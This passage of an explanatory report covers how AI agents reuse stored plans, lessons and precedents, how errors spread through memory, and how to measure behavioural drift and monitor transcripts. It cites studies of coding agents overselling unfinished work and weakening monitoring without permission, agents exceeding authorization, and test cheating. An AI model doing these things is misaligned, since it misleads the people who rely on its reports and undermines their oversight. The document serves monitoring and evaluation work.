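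| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The same claim with no precedents, several times | How often the answer changes by itself |
| No precedents against a search that finds nothing | Whether the search step alone changes the answer |
| Precedents with their real decisions against the same precedents with the decisions reversed | How much a wrong record could change |
| Facts that support payment against facts that support denial, without recorded decisions | How much the facts alone change |
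| Close matches against other claims under the same policy | Whether the influence depends on similarity |

Two or three people should also decide the claims from the written policy, without seeing the agent's answers or the store. The desk can then check whether precedents bring decisions closer to the policy or only closer to one another. This check needs a fair number of claims, because even with 65 requests and six tries each, the estimated effect of the recorded decisions was uncertain by about ten points either way.

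If reversing the recorded decisions changes many answers, the desk should use only precedents that a person has confirmed, and send borderline claims to the supervisor. The agent's answer to a borderline claim depends partly on chance, and storing it as a precedent can turn a chance answer into a policy nobody chose. A lesson an agent draws from a lucky outcome can have the same effect. The desk should also repeat the measurements when it replaces the model, because these effects varied considerably in size between models.

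## When does reusing past reasoning save work, and when does it repeat mistakes?

When the dishwasher claim arrives in June, the deciding agent could reuse the March case in three ways:

| What the agent reuses | Example from the warranty desk | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| A final answer | Pay up to 310 euros | Nothing |
| A plan | Compare the dates, search the phone records, match the call to the machine, ask the supervisor | The facts of the new claim and the decision |
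| A general lesson | Check phone records before denying a late claim | Whether the lesson applies, and everything else |

Reusing the answer saves the most work, but that answer depended on the washing machine's dates and phone note. If the agent reuses the plan instead, it looks up the dishwasher's own dates. The lesson applies to the most cases but saves the least work on each.

### Measured savings

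In *Agentic Plan Caching*, Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025) tested reusing plans. When an agent completes a task correctly, their software removes names, numbers and long reasoning from its log and stores the remaining plan under a keyword. For example, a request to average all the numbers in a document gets the keyword "mean calculation". If a later request gets the same keyword, a small model adapts the stored plan to the new request. Otherwise, a larger, more expensive model, GPT-4o, plans the task from scratch.

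Compared with having GPT-4o plan every task, this cut cost by 50.31 percent and waiting time by 27.28 percent on average, while keeping 96.61 percent of the accuracy. Part of the saving comes from using the small model to plan whenever a stored plan exists.

Zhang and colleagues also tried returning a stored response whenever a new query was close enough in meaning to an old one. This often matched queries that needed different answers, and accuracy fell substantially. Giving the small model the full log of a past run also worked less well than giving it a plan. On questions about company finances, it reached 72.0 percent accuracy with full logs and 85.5 percent with plans, and the full logs cost slightly more.

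Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, tested the reuse of lessons. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes short lessons from the run, including from failures. The software adds the most relevant lessons to the agent's instructions for later tasks. Ouyang and colleagues compared this with an agent that had no memory and with two other kinds of memory, on tasks in the web-browsing benchmark WebArena:

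| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5%, 9.7 steps | 46.7%, 8.8 steps | 41.7%, 8.0 steps |
| Past runs (Synapse) | 42.1%, 9.2 steps | 47.7%, 8.5 steps | 42.6%, 7.9 steps |
| Routines taken from past runs (Agent Workflow Memory) | 44.1%, 9.0 steps | 47.6%, 8.7 steps | 40.8%, 8.9 steps |
| Lessons (ReasoningBank) | 48.8%, 8.3 steps | 53.9%, 7.4 steps | 46.3%, 7.3 steps |

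The percentages are success rates. Lessons raised them by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points compared with no memory, and agents needed fewer steps. The step counts include only interactions with a website, not the extra model calls used to judge the runs and write the lessons.

A newer study found that stored lessons can do worse than stored runs. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, let agents practise on household, shopping and science tasks in simulated environments, then tested them on new tasks. They used three models with openly available weights. One of the designs, which they call Anti-Persistence, stores only past runs and their outcomes. If a new task calls for guidance, a model writes it from similar runs, and the software deletes the guidance after the task. These are averages over the nine combinations of model and environment:

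| What the agent kept | Success on new tasks | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | Not reported |
| Lessons | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| Runs and lessons | 49.3% | 9.5 |
| Runs | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Runs, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% | 9.3 |

Every kind of memory did better on average than none. Anti-Persistence used the fewest calls overall, but only slightly fewer than plain runs, and it used more than plain runs in five of the nine combinations. An agent may also make few calls because it gave up early. With runs and lessons together, one model made about one call per science task and solved only 7.2 percent of the tasks.

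### The break-even rule

Cheaper decisions are a bad bargain if they cause expensive errors. Let *d* be the cost of deciding afresh and *r* the cost of retrieving and checking a past decision. Let *p* be the error rate of reused decisions, *q* the error rate of fresh ones and *L* the loss from an error. A reused decision costs *r* + *pL* on average and a fresh one costs *d* + *qL*, so reuse pays when

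$$(p - q)L < d - r$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a fresh decision costs $0.40, retrieving and checking an old one costs $0.05, and an error costs $20:

$$p - q < \frac{0.40 - 0.05}{20} = 0.0175$$

Reuse can then add at most 1.75 percentage points of error. If an error costs $310, roughly what a wrongly paid repair might cost, the limit falls to 0.11 points, or about one extra error in 900 claims. When errors are this expensive, the price of model calls should have little influence on a desk's decision.

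Plan caching keeps 96.61 percent of GPT-4o's accuracy, which may not be enough under this rule. If GPT-4o gets 90 percent of tasks right, plan caching would make about three more errors in every 100 tasks, which is over the limit in the first illustration.

Reuse cut Zhang and colleagues' total cost on GAIA, a benchmark of varied research questions, from $69.02 to $16.27, while accuracy fell from 37.58 to 36.97 percent. If they used GAIA's 165 public questions, correct answers fell from 62 to 61. On these figures, reuse saved money overall if the additional wrong answer cost less than about $53. A difference of one answer could easily be due to chance, so the true break-even cost may be much higher or lower.

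Reuse can be worthwhile even when retrieval costs more than deciding from scratch, if it makes decisions more accurate, as ReasoningBank's lessons did on WebArena. If each error costs $20, reducing the error rate by two percentage points is worth $0.40 per decision on average.

The rule applies to one decision at a time. If the desk stores each new decision for reuse, an error today can also raise *p* for later claims.

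### How mistakes spread through stored runs

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, using three agents that learned from their own past runs. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Most of the tests used GPT-4o mini.

Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the old output was right, but an agent will also copy a wrong one, and the copy may then be stored as another example.

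They compared four rules for what to store, starting from the same initial memory:

| What the software added | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that matched the known correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run led to worse performance than storing nothing new, most clearly for the first two agents. Storing only the runs that a language model approved helped the hospital agent a great deal, but the driving agent still performed worse than it did with its starting memory. The last row represents careful human review, which few companies could afford for every run.

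Xiong and colleagues also repeated the driving agent's test with the same retrieved examples, but replaced the agent's own outputs with the correct paths. The agent did better with the corrected examples. This gap widened over more tasks when the software stored every run, or every run that a language model approved. Since only the outputs differed, this is good evidence that errors in the examples caused the decline.

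### How mistakes return after deletion

A mistake in a lesson can survive even if someone deletes the lesson. Suppose the warranty desk's store contains the mistaken lesson that phone notice is always enough. In June, the deciding agent follows it and pays for the dishwasher without asking the supervisor. In July, somebody removes the lesson, but the log of the June claim remains. In August, a model that looks for lessons in past claims reads that log and writes the same lesson again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Superseding the lesson has the same weakness unless the software also follows the links to whatever came from it.

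Wang and colleagues break the chance of this happening into three factors:

$$\Pr(\text{error returns to the store}) = a \cdot b \cdot c$$

Here *a* is the chance that a model writing a lesson reads a run that had access to a flawed lesson, *b* is the chance that the new lesson is then flawed as well, and *c* is the chance that the software stores it. With invented values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, there is an 8 percent chance of storing another flawed lesson this way each time a model writes one. Deleting the original lesson doesn't change the runs already in the store. The desk could keep runs that had access to it away from the model that writes lessons, which makes *a* zero, or reject flawed lessons before storing them, which makes *c* zero.

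The evidence that this happens in practice is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as flawed if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that did not. In most of six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often, by up to 55 percentage points. But agents may retrieve certain lessons mainly for difficult tasks, which would make both the ancestor and its descendants look flawed. Wang and colleagues also did not report how many lessons were in each group, and they describe the result as an association.

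Their more direct test of storing guidance compared two versions of the system. Both wrote guidance for the current task in the same way, but one deleted it afterwards and the other stored it for later tasks.

| Model and environment | Guidance deleted | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
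| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Deleting the guidance was better in all four cases. The stored guidance may have been a poor fit for later tasks, so this result does not show that flawed lessons propagated. Errors can still return after deletion, because the software keeps runs that the temporary guidance influenced.

### Old successes under new rules

A correct stored run may still mislead an agent if the environment has changed since it was recorded. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents successful past runs of household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home where agents act through text commands. The runs came from an older version of the setup, in which some commands had a different form.

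With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the agent completed 72.4 percent of 134 tasks without retrieved runs and 20.1 percent with them. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the success rate fell from 87.3 to 69.4 percent. Shortening the runs helped the smaller model only a little. Changing 19 of 877 lines to the current command forms raised the success rate to 82.1 percent for the smaller model and 88.1 percent for the larger one.

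Li and colleagues then built a program, MATE, that corrects outdated commands from a fixed list and condenses each run. With MATE, the models reached 81.3 and 93.3 percent while reading about a tenth as much text as they did with the full runs. The gain over no memory was statistically significant only for the larger model. With recent runs, whose commands were already up to date, the smaller model did slightly better with the full text (79.9 percent) than with MATE's condensed version (76.9 percent).

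The warranty desk could have the same problem if it replaced its payment system in April. The March plan would still list the right steps, but the command that sends the money would be out of date. The fixed list in MATE works because somebody knows exactly what changed, but it cannot correct a command that isn't on it.

### Lessons drawn from bad luck

A good decision can have a bad outcome by chance. People still often judge a decision by its outcome, which Baron and Hershey (1988) called outcome bias. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether such chance outcomes affect the lessons that language models write.

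The study used 256 invented situations, each with a routine task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could each do it. A log listed how often each tool had worked in its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80 to 93 percent of those runs and the worse one in 50 to 70 percent. In a scripted earlier run, an agent chose the better tool, which then either worked or failed because of a temporary error.

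A model wrote a lesson from this run, using ReasoningBank's instructions with small changes. A new session of the same model then received the log, the result of the earlier run and one memory item, and chose a tool for the next run. The log always contained enough evidence to choose correctly, because one more failure could not make the better tool the worse one. These are the average results for 11 models:

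| Memory item | Chose the worse tool after the better one had failed | Chose the worse tool after the better one had worked |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from the failure | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Lesson written from the success | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| An irrelevant note | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The failure alone hardly affected the choice, as the result for the irrelevant note shows. The lesson alone hardly affected it either. Nakayashiki's main measure takes the effect of the failure on models that read the lesson matching the earlier run's outcome and subtracts its effect on models that read the irrelevant note:

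$$(11.6 - 0.1) - (0.4 - 0.1) = 11.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The 95 percent interval for the overall effect is 9.7 to 12.6 points. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the situations where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. It was 18.1 points in the other half, where a model could reasonably have suspected that the tool was still broken.

Lucky successes, by contrast, had almost no effect. After the worse tool had happened to work, models given the resulting lesson chose that tool in 0.4 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent for models given an irrelevant note. One possible reason for the difference is that ReasoningBank uses separate instructions for failures, which ask the model why the run failed and how to prevent it next time, and so assume that the agent did something wrong. Nakayashiki did not test this explanation.

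In one case, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should switch to the other backup tool if the first one fails during a run. The next session applied this advice at the start of a new run and chose the worse tool. Claude Opus 5.5 described a similar failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended keeping the better tool.

### Differences between models, and two partial remedies

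Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first asks the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The second uses the same instructions after successes and failures, and tells the model to say so if nothing needs to change. The table gives the share of cases in which models chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one:

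| Model | Original instructions | Judge the decision | Same instructions for both outcomes | Irrelevant note instead of a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
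| Average of all 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Of the other five models, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the worse tool in 5.1 percent of cases with the original instructions, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 3.1 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Each model read only its own lessons, so the study cannot show whether the better models write better lessons or are less easily misled by bad ones.

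Neither remedy noticeably helped Mistral Large 4. Both may also make agents worse at noticing when a tool has broken, which a warranty desk needs them to do. The study could not detect this drawback because none of its failures meant that a tool had become less reliable, so a model that never drew any lesson from a failure would have scored perfectly.

The study covers a single lesson, which each model read once before choosing between two tools, so it does not show how often this happens in real work. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before running the experiment, which makes selective reporting less likely. But language models did most of the design, analysis and reviewing, and no outside person had reviewed the study.

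### Constraints that nobody rechecks

An agent may also inherit a rule that was correct when another agent wrote it down. Suppose the shared store contains a note that the desk can pay exceptions below 500 euros without the supervisor's approval, but the company abolished this rule in April. In June, the deciding agent plans to pay 310 euros for the dishwasher. The note links to the current policy, but the agent has time to check only some of its notes.

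*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), also by Nakayashiki, examines which notes agents check in such a situation. It builds on Nakayashiki's finding that agents with a limited number of checks spend them mostly on memories that support their existing plan. They check a memory far less often when it states a constraint that matters to the decision than when the same memory leaves the constraint out. The study compares this to people's habit of testing an idea by looking where they expect to confirm it.

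Agents in the experiment could check two records, and the links to the sources were correct and worked. In one condition, the agent chose both records. In the others, the software redirected one of the agent's checks, either to the record the decision depended on or to a random record that didn't matter. Comparing these conditions separates the benefit of checking the right record from the effect of merely changing the agent's choice.

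Provenance links are therefore not enough to protect the desk from outdated rules. If the agent decides for itself what to check, it might confirm the dishwasher's purchase date twice but never open the policy, and so fail to notice that the rule has been abolished.

### Which checks the evidence supports

Before the warranty desk reuses a decision, its software should automatically look up the current policy version, the spending limit and the supervisor's conditions. This needs no judgment from a model, and it means the agent doesn't decide what to check. The software should also check that the desk's tools still accept the commands in a stored plan. The evidence for this second check is strong for ALFWorld, where a few outdated lines caused most of the harm, but other environments may change in ways that are harder to list.

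It is less clear who should decide what goes into the store. Xiong and colleagues also tested deleting examples that had led to poor results when agents used them. Deletion raised the network agent's success rate from 63.3 to 67.7 percent when the software judged results against the correct answers. When a language model judged them, the rate fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, probably because the model removed useful examples. A desk that relies on a language model for this should first test it on claims that people have already decided.

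Having a stronger model check lessons can make them more useful, but even lessons that look correct can interfere with better guidance. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check each lesson before the software stored it. On shopping tasks, this raised the success rate of an agent that relied on stored lessons from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. But when they added the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0 to 44.0 percent.

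*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary report from IBM, argues that an append-only memory fills up with duplicates and outdated advice. It proposes that the software compare each new item with the existing ones, then add it, merge it, replace an older item with it, quarantine it or reject it. The desk should apply such rules only to the selection that agents retrieve, since its auditors need the full records.

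If the desk stores lessons, it should test its own model with chance failures, because results varied widely between models. A test with planted instructions would not replace this one. Kimi K3 never followed Nakayashiki's planted instruction to use the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 followed it in only 4 of 1,024 cases, but both were misled by lessons they had written themselves.

The desk also needs to know *p* and *q*. It can estimate them by having agents decide a random sample of claims without access to the store, then asking people to judge both these fresh decisions and the reused ones. Small differences take many claims to detect. If fresh decisions are wrong 5 percent of the time and reused ones 6.75 percent, the desk would need about 2,800 claims of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A small desk can't measure that precisely, so it would be safer to reuse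 plans for routine claims and decide the expensive ones afresh.

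## How can behaviour be compared across situations and over time?

Suppose the appliance company replaces release 14 of the deciding agent with release 15 in September. The supervisor wants to know whether the desk still treats late claims as it did in the spring. The decision records allow three comparisons:

| Comparison | Example | What it can show | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Give the agent one late claim twice, with a polite letter and with a rude one | Whether a single feature changes the decision | The rude letter may differ in other ways, such as leaving out a date |
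| Replay | Run the spring's claims through release 15 | Whether a new model or policy changes decisions on the same claims | The shared memory has grown since the spring |
| Trend | Plot the share of late claims paid each month | How the desk's decisions changed in practice | The desk may have received different claims or logged them differently |

### Matched pairs

A difference between the decisions on two versions of a claim means little until the desk has measured how often identical claims get different decisions. If decisions differ in 9 of 100 pairs where one letter is rude, and in 8 of 100 pairs of identical claims, there is no good evidence that rudeness affects the decision.

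The supervisor could also look for pairs among real claims. These are less well matched than invented pairs, because two customers with the same delay still differ in their appliances, their evidence and how they write. But they are more realistic, and invented pairs test only the features somebody thought of.

Twenty claims in five wordings each provide less evidence than 100 different claims, because paraphrases tend to get similar answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) uses six paraphrases of each test question but, for this reason, treats the question as the unit in the statistics.

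### Replaying old claims on a new release

A replay also needs a baseline, because repeating a borderline request unchanged can produce a different decision, as it did in the approvals experiment by Yao and colleagues.

The supervisor picks 800 past claims at random and splits them into two groups of 400. She runs release 14 twice on the first group, and it reverses itself on 40 claims, or 10 percent. She runs each release once on the second group, and they differ on 72 claims, or 18 percent. The excess is 8 percentage points, with this 95 percent interval:

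$$0.18 - 0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{400} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{400}} \approx 0.08 \pm 0.05$$

The true excess is therefore probably between 3 and 13 points. Release 15 almost certainly changes the decisions on some claims. Without the first group, however, the supervisor might have attributed all 72 differences to the release, when an unchanged agent would have produced about 40.

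Kaplan puts the smallest change that a test would detect 80 percent of the time at 2.8 standard errors, which is about 7 points here. Detecting a change half that size as often would take four times as many claims.

The excess has a blind spot for borderline claims. Let *p* be the chance that release 14 pays a particular claim and *q* the chance that release 15 does. Release 14 disagrees with itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the two releases disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the first from the second gives

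$$\text{excess} = (q - p)(1 - 2p)$$

If release 14 pays a claim half the time and release 15 always pays it, the excess is zero, although the agent has changed a great deal. The supervisor should therefore run release 15 twice as well, and subtract the average of the two releases' self-disagreement rates from the rate at which they disagree with each other. The result is (*p* − *q*)², where *p* and *q* are the two releases' probabilities of paying, so it is zero only if both are equally likely to pay. In this example it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

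She also has to choose which memory the agents read. Even if she hides the recorded decision on each claim, as in the rerun of decision 412, the cases added since the spring may influence release 15. Running four combinations separates the two changes:

| | Memory as it was in the spring | Memory in September |
|---|---|---|
| Release 14 | Baseline | Effect of the larger memory |
| Release 15 | Effect of the new model | Effect of both together |

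*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses a related design with two small models. It runs each prompt 20 or 30 times and compares exact repeats with slightly reworded prompts and with prompts that contain the model's previous answer.

To test a new policy, the desk would keep the release fixed and change only the policy text. Under version 4, which counts a phone call as notice, the agent should pay more of the claims where the customer had phoned earlier. Changed decisions on other claims would be a warning sign. But a replay can't show how customers will react to the policy, for example by phoning more often once they know a call is enough.

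### The same approval rate with different decisions

The 72 differences may not affect the approval rate at all:

| | Release 15 pays | Release 15 denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 14 pays | 204 | 36 | 240 |
| Release 14 denies | 36 | 124 | 160 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

Both releases pay 60 percent of the claims, so a monthly chart of that rate would show no change. The supervisor should read the two groups of 36. If release 15 has become more generous about phone calls and stricter about missing receipts, those changes cancel out only for this mix of claims.

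A steady rate can also reflect steady behaviour in individual cases. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents went beyond their authorization in multi-step tasks. Over four runs, the standard deviation of each model's rate was below 0.02. Tasks with a violation in at least one run had violations in about 83 to 86 percent of runs. The same tasks therefore accounted for most of the violations, which makes them a good place to start repairs.

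### Trends in live decisions

A trend reflects everything a replay leaves out, such as new customers, the agent's growing memory and the supervisor's habits, so it rarely shows what caused a change.

The mix of cases alone can make a large difference. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research organisation Transluce, had automated judges look for two kinds of misbehaviour in 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents. Some came from a public dataset, SWE-chat, and the others from Transluce's own work:

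| Severe misbehaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling success, such as declaring an incomplete task done | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Weakening monitoring or review without permission | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

Suppose half of a company's transcripts come from each kind of use, and the first kind's share later grows to 80 percent. The overall rate of overselling would rise from 0.95 to 1.46 percent even if no agent behaved differently. The warranty desk can reduce this problem by comparing months within groups of similar claims, such as claims that were less than 30 days late and followed an earlier phone call.

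Changes in logging can also look like changes in behaviour. If the desk pays 600 claims and denies 400, but records only half of the denials, its records show an approval rate of 75 percent. Once it records every denial, the recorded rate falls to 60 percent. Agents that choose which decisions to record can distort the rate in the same way without anyone noticing. The supervisor can check for this by comparing the number of records with the number of claims in the mail system, which the agents don't control.

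A model sometimes changes while keeping the same name. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. The desk could watch for such changes by running the same 100 old claims every month. It would have to keep the results out of the shared memory, so that the agent doesn't look up its own earlier answers, and review the expected answers whenever the policy changes.

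### Comparing principles as well as outcomes

Two releases can make the same decision for different reasons. Release 14 might deny a late claim under clause 4, while release 15 denies it because the customer hasn't proved the fault. The customer gets nothing either way, but in the second case she could send better proof and be paid.

To compare reasons, the desk needs a list of principles, each with a definition and an example. Two people then read the same sample of records and mark the main principle in each, without seeing the date, the release or each other's answers. They should read the rationale as well as the principle field, because a field's meaning may vary even between records in the same format.

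The two coders will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p* with the subscript *o* is the share of records on which the coders agree, and *p* with the subscript *e* is the share expected by chance. Suppose each coder assigns 80 of 100 records to clause 4 and 20 to clause 9, and they agree on 86. Chance agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.18 / 0.32, or about 0.56. The 86 percent overstates the coders' reliability because it includes agreement expected by chance. They should discuss their 14 disagreements, improve the definitions and try again on new records before anyone counts principles by month.

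The supervisor can then look for records that cite the same principle but reach different decisions. If the desk paid one claim under clause 9 and denied another with an equally early phone call, the facts may differ in a relevant way. If they don't, she can rerun both claims several times to see whether they are borderline. If each claim gets the same decision every time, she should look for an unrecorded influence, starting with remarks in the messages that the rationale doesn't mention.

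The general principles a model states are a poor substitute for comparing its decisions. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which show in their choices. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared answers to a 40-item questionnaire about values with choices in realistic scenarios. The correlation was 0.4 for people and 0.3 for language models, so the models' answers accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation in their choices.

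### What studies of drift have found

Kaplan's study is unusually careful about measurement error. It trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, with a different share of subtly harmful answers in each. The copies then answered 180 versions of 30 questions, which tested whether they would decline resources, access or influence beyond what a task needed. The table gives the change in the share of answers that declined, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice:

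| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

The copy in the third row would have passed a test with reasoning on, but it changed by 30 points when Kaplan switched reasoning off. If the warranty desk later shortens the agent's reasoning to save money, the agent's decisions may shift even though the model is the same. Each record should therefore state the reasoning setting as well as the release.

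Every version answered each question twice, and on this set the two samples differed by 0.6 points on average over 40 versions. The 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40, about as many as chance would produce. A preliminary run also covered seven kinds of behaviour, and their combined score did not change, although two of the seven clearly did. The desk could miss similar changes if it combined late claims, missing receipts and repeat repairs into one consistency score.

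The study used two small models, chat questions and deliberately harmful training, so it doesn't show how often deployed agents drift. Kaplan also reports that readings of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

Subjective questions need their own baseline. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asked two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to predict the emoji that belongs to a tweet. Over half of the queries got inconsistent answers across five runs, even with randomness set low. Both models were highly consistent on a mathematical task. If the baseline came from simple date calculations, ordinary variation in the desk's judgment calls would look like drift. The form of the question also matters. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Rozen and colleagues found in 2025 that how coherent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers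 elicit them.

There is much less evidence about agents at work. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) describes the values of autonomous agents as largely unexplored. *Agent Drift* (2026) is based on 847 simulated workflows. Its figures, such as a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable, depend on the simulation's assumptions and shouldn't be used to decide when to check a real agent.

### Tools that read thousands of transcripts

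People can't read every record when there are thousands. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used AI reviewers to look for cheating in its tests because reading every transcript by hand wasn't feasible. Several tools now support this kind of review.

Docent, from Transluce, searches transcripts and groups similar ones. Users can also change a recorded run partway through and let the agent continue from there, which makes Docent suitable for creating matched pairs of runs. According to its documentation, Docent turns a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure for a judging model, and people can label runs by hand for comparison.

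Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built with Meridian Labs, runs "scanners" over transcripts. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* defines these as functions that turn part of a transcript into a readable result, such as whether an agent refused its task. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes building a scanner to detect refusals in cybersecurity tests. An initial search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals because models phrased them differently, especially across model generations. A refusal rate based on keywords could therefore fall because a new model apologises less, even if it refuses just as often.

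They then had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. The model's choices matched a researcher's labels for 99.0 percent of 400 samples. Its F1 score for detecting whether there was a refusal was 0.998. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, and its maximum is 1.

These figures are limited evidence. Only one person labelled the samples, and the guide names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but attributes the scores to Sonnet 4. Dubois and colleagues also changed the definition of an indirect refusal after reviewing the results, then tested the scanner on the same samples again. For more subjective behaviour, they recommend several human raters who don't know the scanner's answers. They also advise checking some transcripts the scanner did not flag and validating the scanner again whenever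 its model changes.

A judge that makes errors can still detect a change in behaviour. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after, unless the change consists entirely of things the judge misses. In Kaplan's check, the judge agreed with reviewers on 96 percent of the replies that took a clear position, but the reviewers were an AI assistant, which labelled all 60 replies in the sample, and Kaplan, who labelled only 20. The warranty desk should at least use the same version of its judge for both periods, and score the spring's records again if the judge has changed.

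Petri creates new conversations for testing instead of reading old ones. One model, the auditor, simulates users and tools, and another scores the resulting transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) applied it to 14 models with 111 starting instructions, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the tests look more realistic. Anthropic has used Petri to compare every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 with other models.

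Anthropic designed the judge to pass the most concerning transcripts to human reviewers, who can catch its false alarms but not the misbehaviour it missed. When the set of scenarios grows, average scores from different editions are comparable only on the scenarios those editions share. The auditor also writes a new conversation each time, so two models never face exactly the same case, which a matched pair would require.

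### Judges that remember earlier cases

The reviewing agent at the warranty desk could keep notes on how it judged earlier decisions. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that most agents used as judges remember only the current case. One exception, a fact-checking system, stores cases that scored badly and uses them to revise its test scenarios.

Such notes could make the reviewer more consistent. If it decides in March that a phone note without a serial number is weak evidence, it can apply the same standard in June. But if it wrongly notes that phone claims don't need the supervisor's approval, it will mark every later unauthorized payment on a phone claim as correct. The monthly chart would then show better compliance even though behaviour had not improved.

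Nobody seems to have measured properly whether the benefit of giving a judge memory outweighs the risk of spreading errors. You et al. mention one experiment in which a judge's memory brought limited benefit and may have spread errors, but that memory held material from a single case. In the *AMEL* experiments, earlier judgments in a conversation influenced later ones, which suggests that the risk exists even without a permanent store.

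The desk can test its reviewer by giving it the same 200 records in two orders, starting each run with an empty memory. It also needs a third run that repeats the first order, to show how much the verdicts vary when the order stays the same. If the verdicts differ more between orders than between repeats, the earlier cases are affecting the later verdicts.

For the monthly chart, the desk should freeze the reviewer's notes and score every month with the same version. It can let another copy learn, provided a person approves each new rule. Each verdict should link to the notes used to reach it, so that the desk can rescore it if a note proves wrong.
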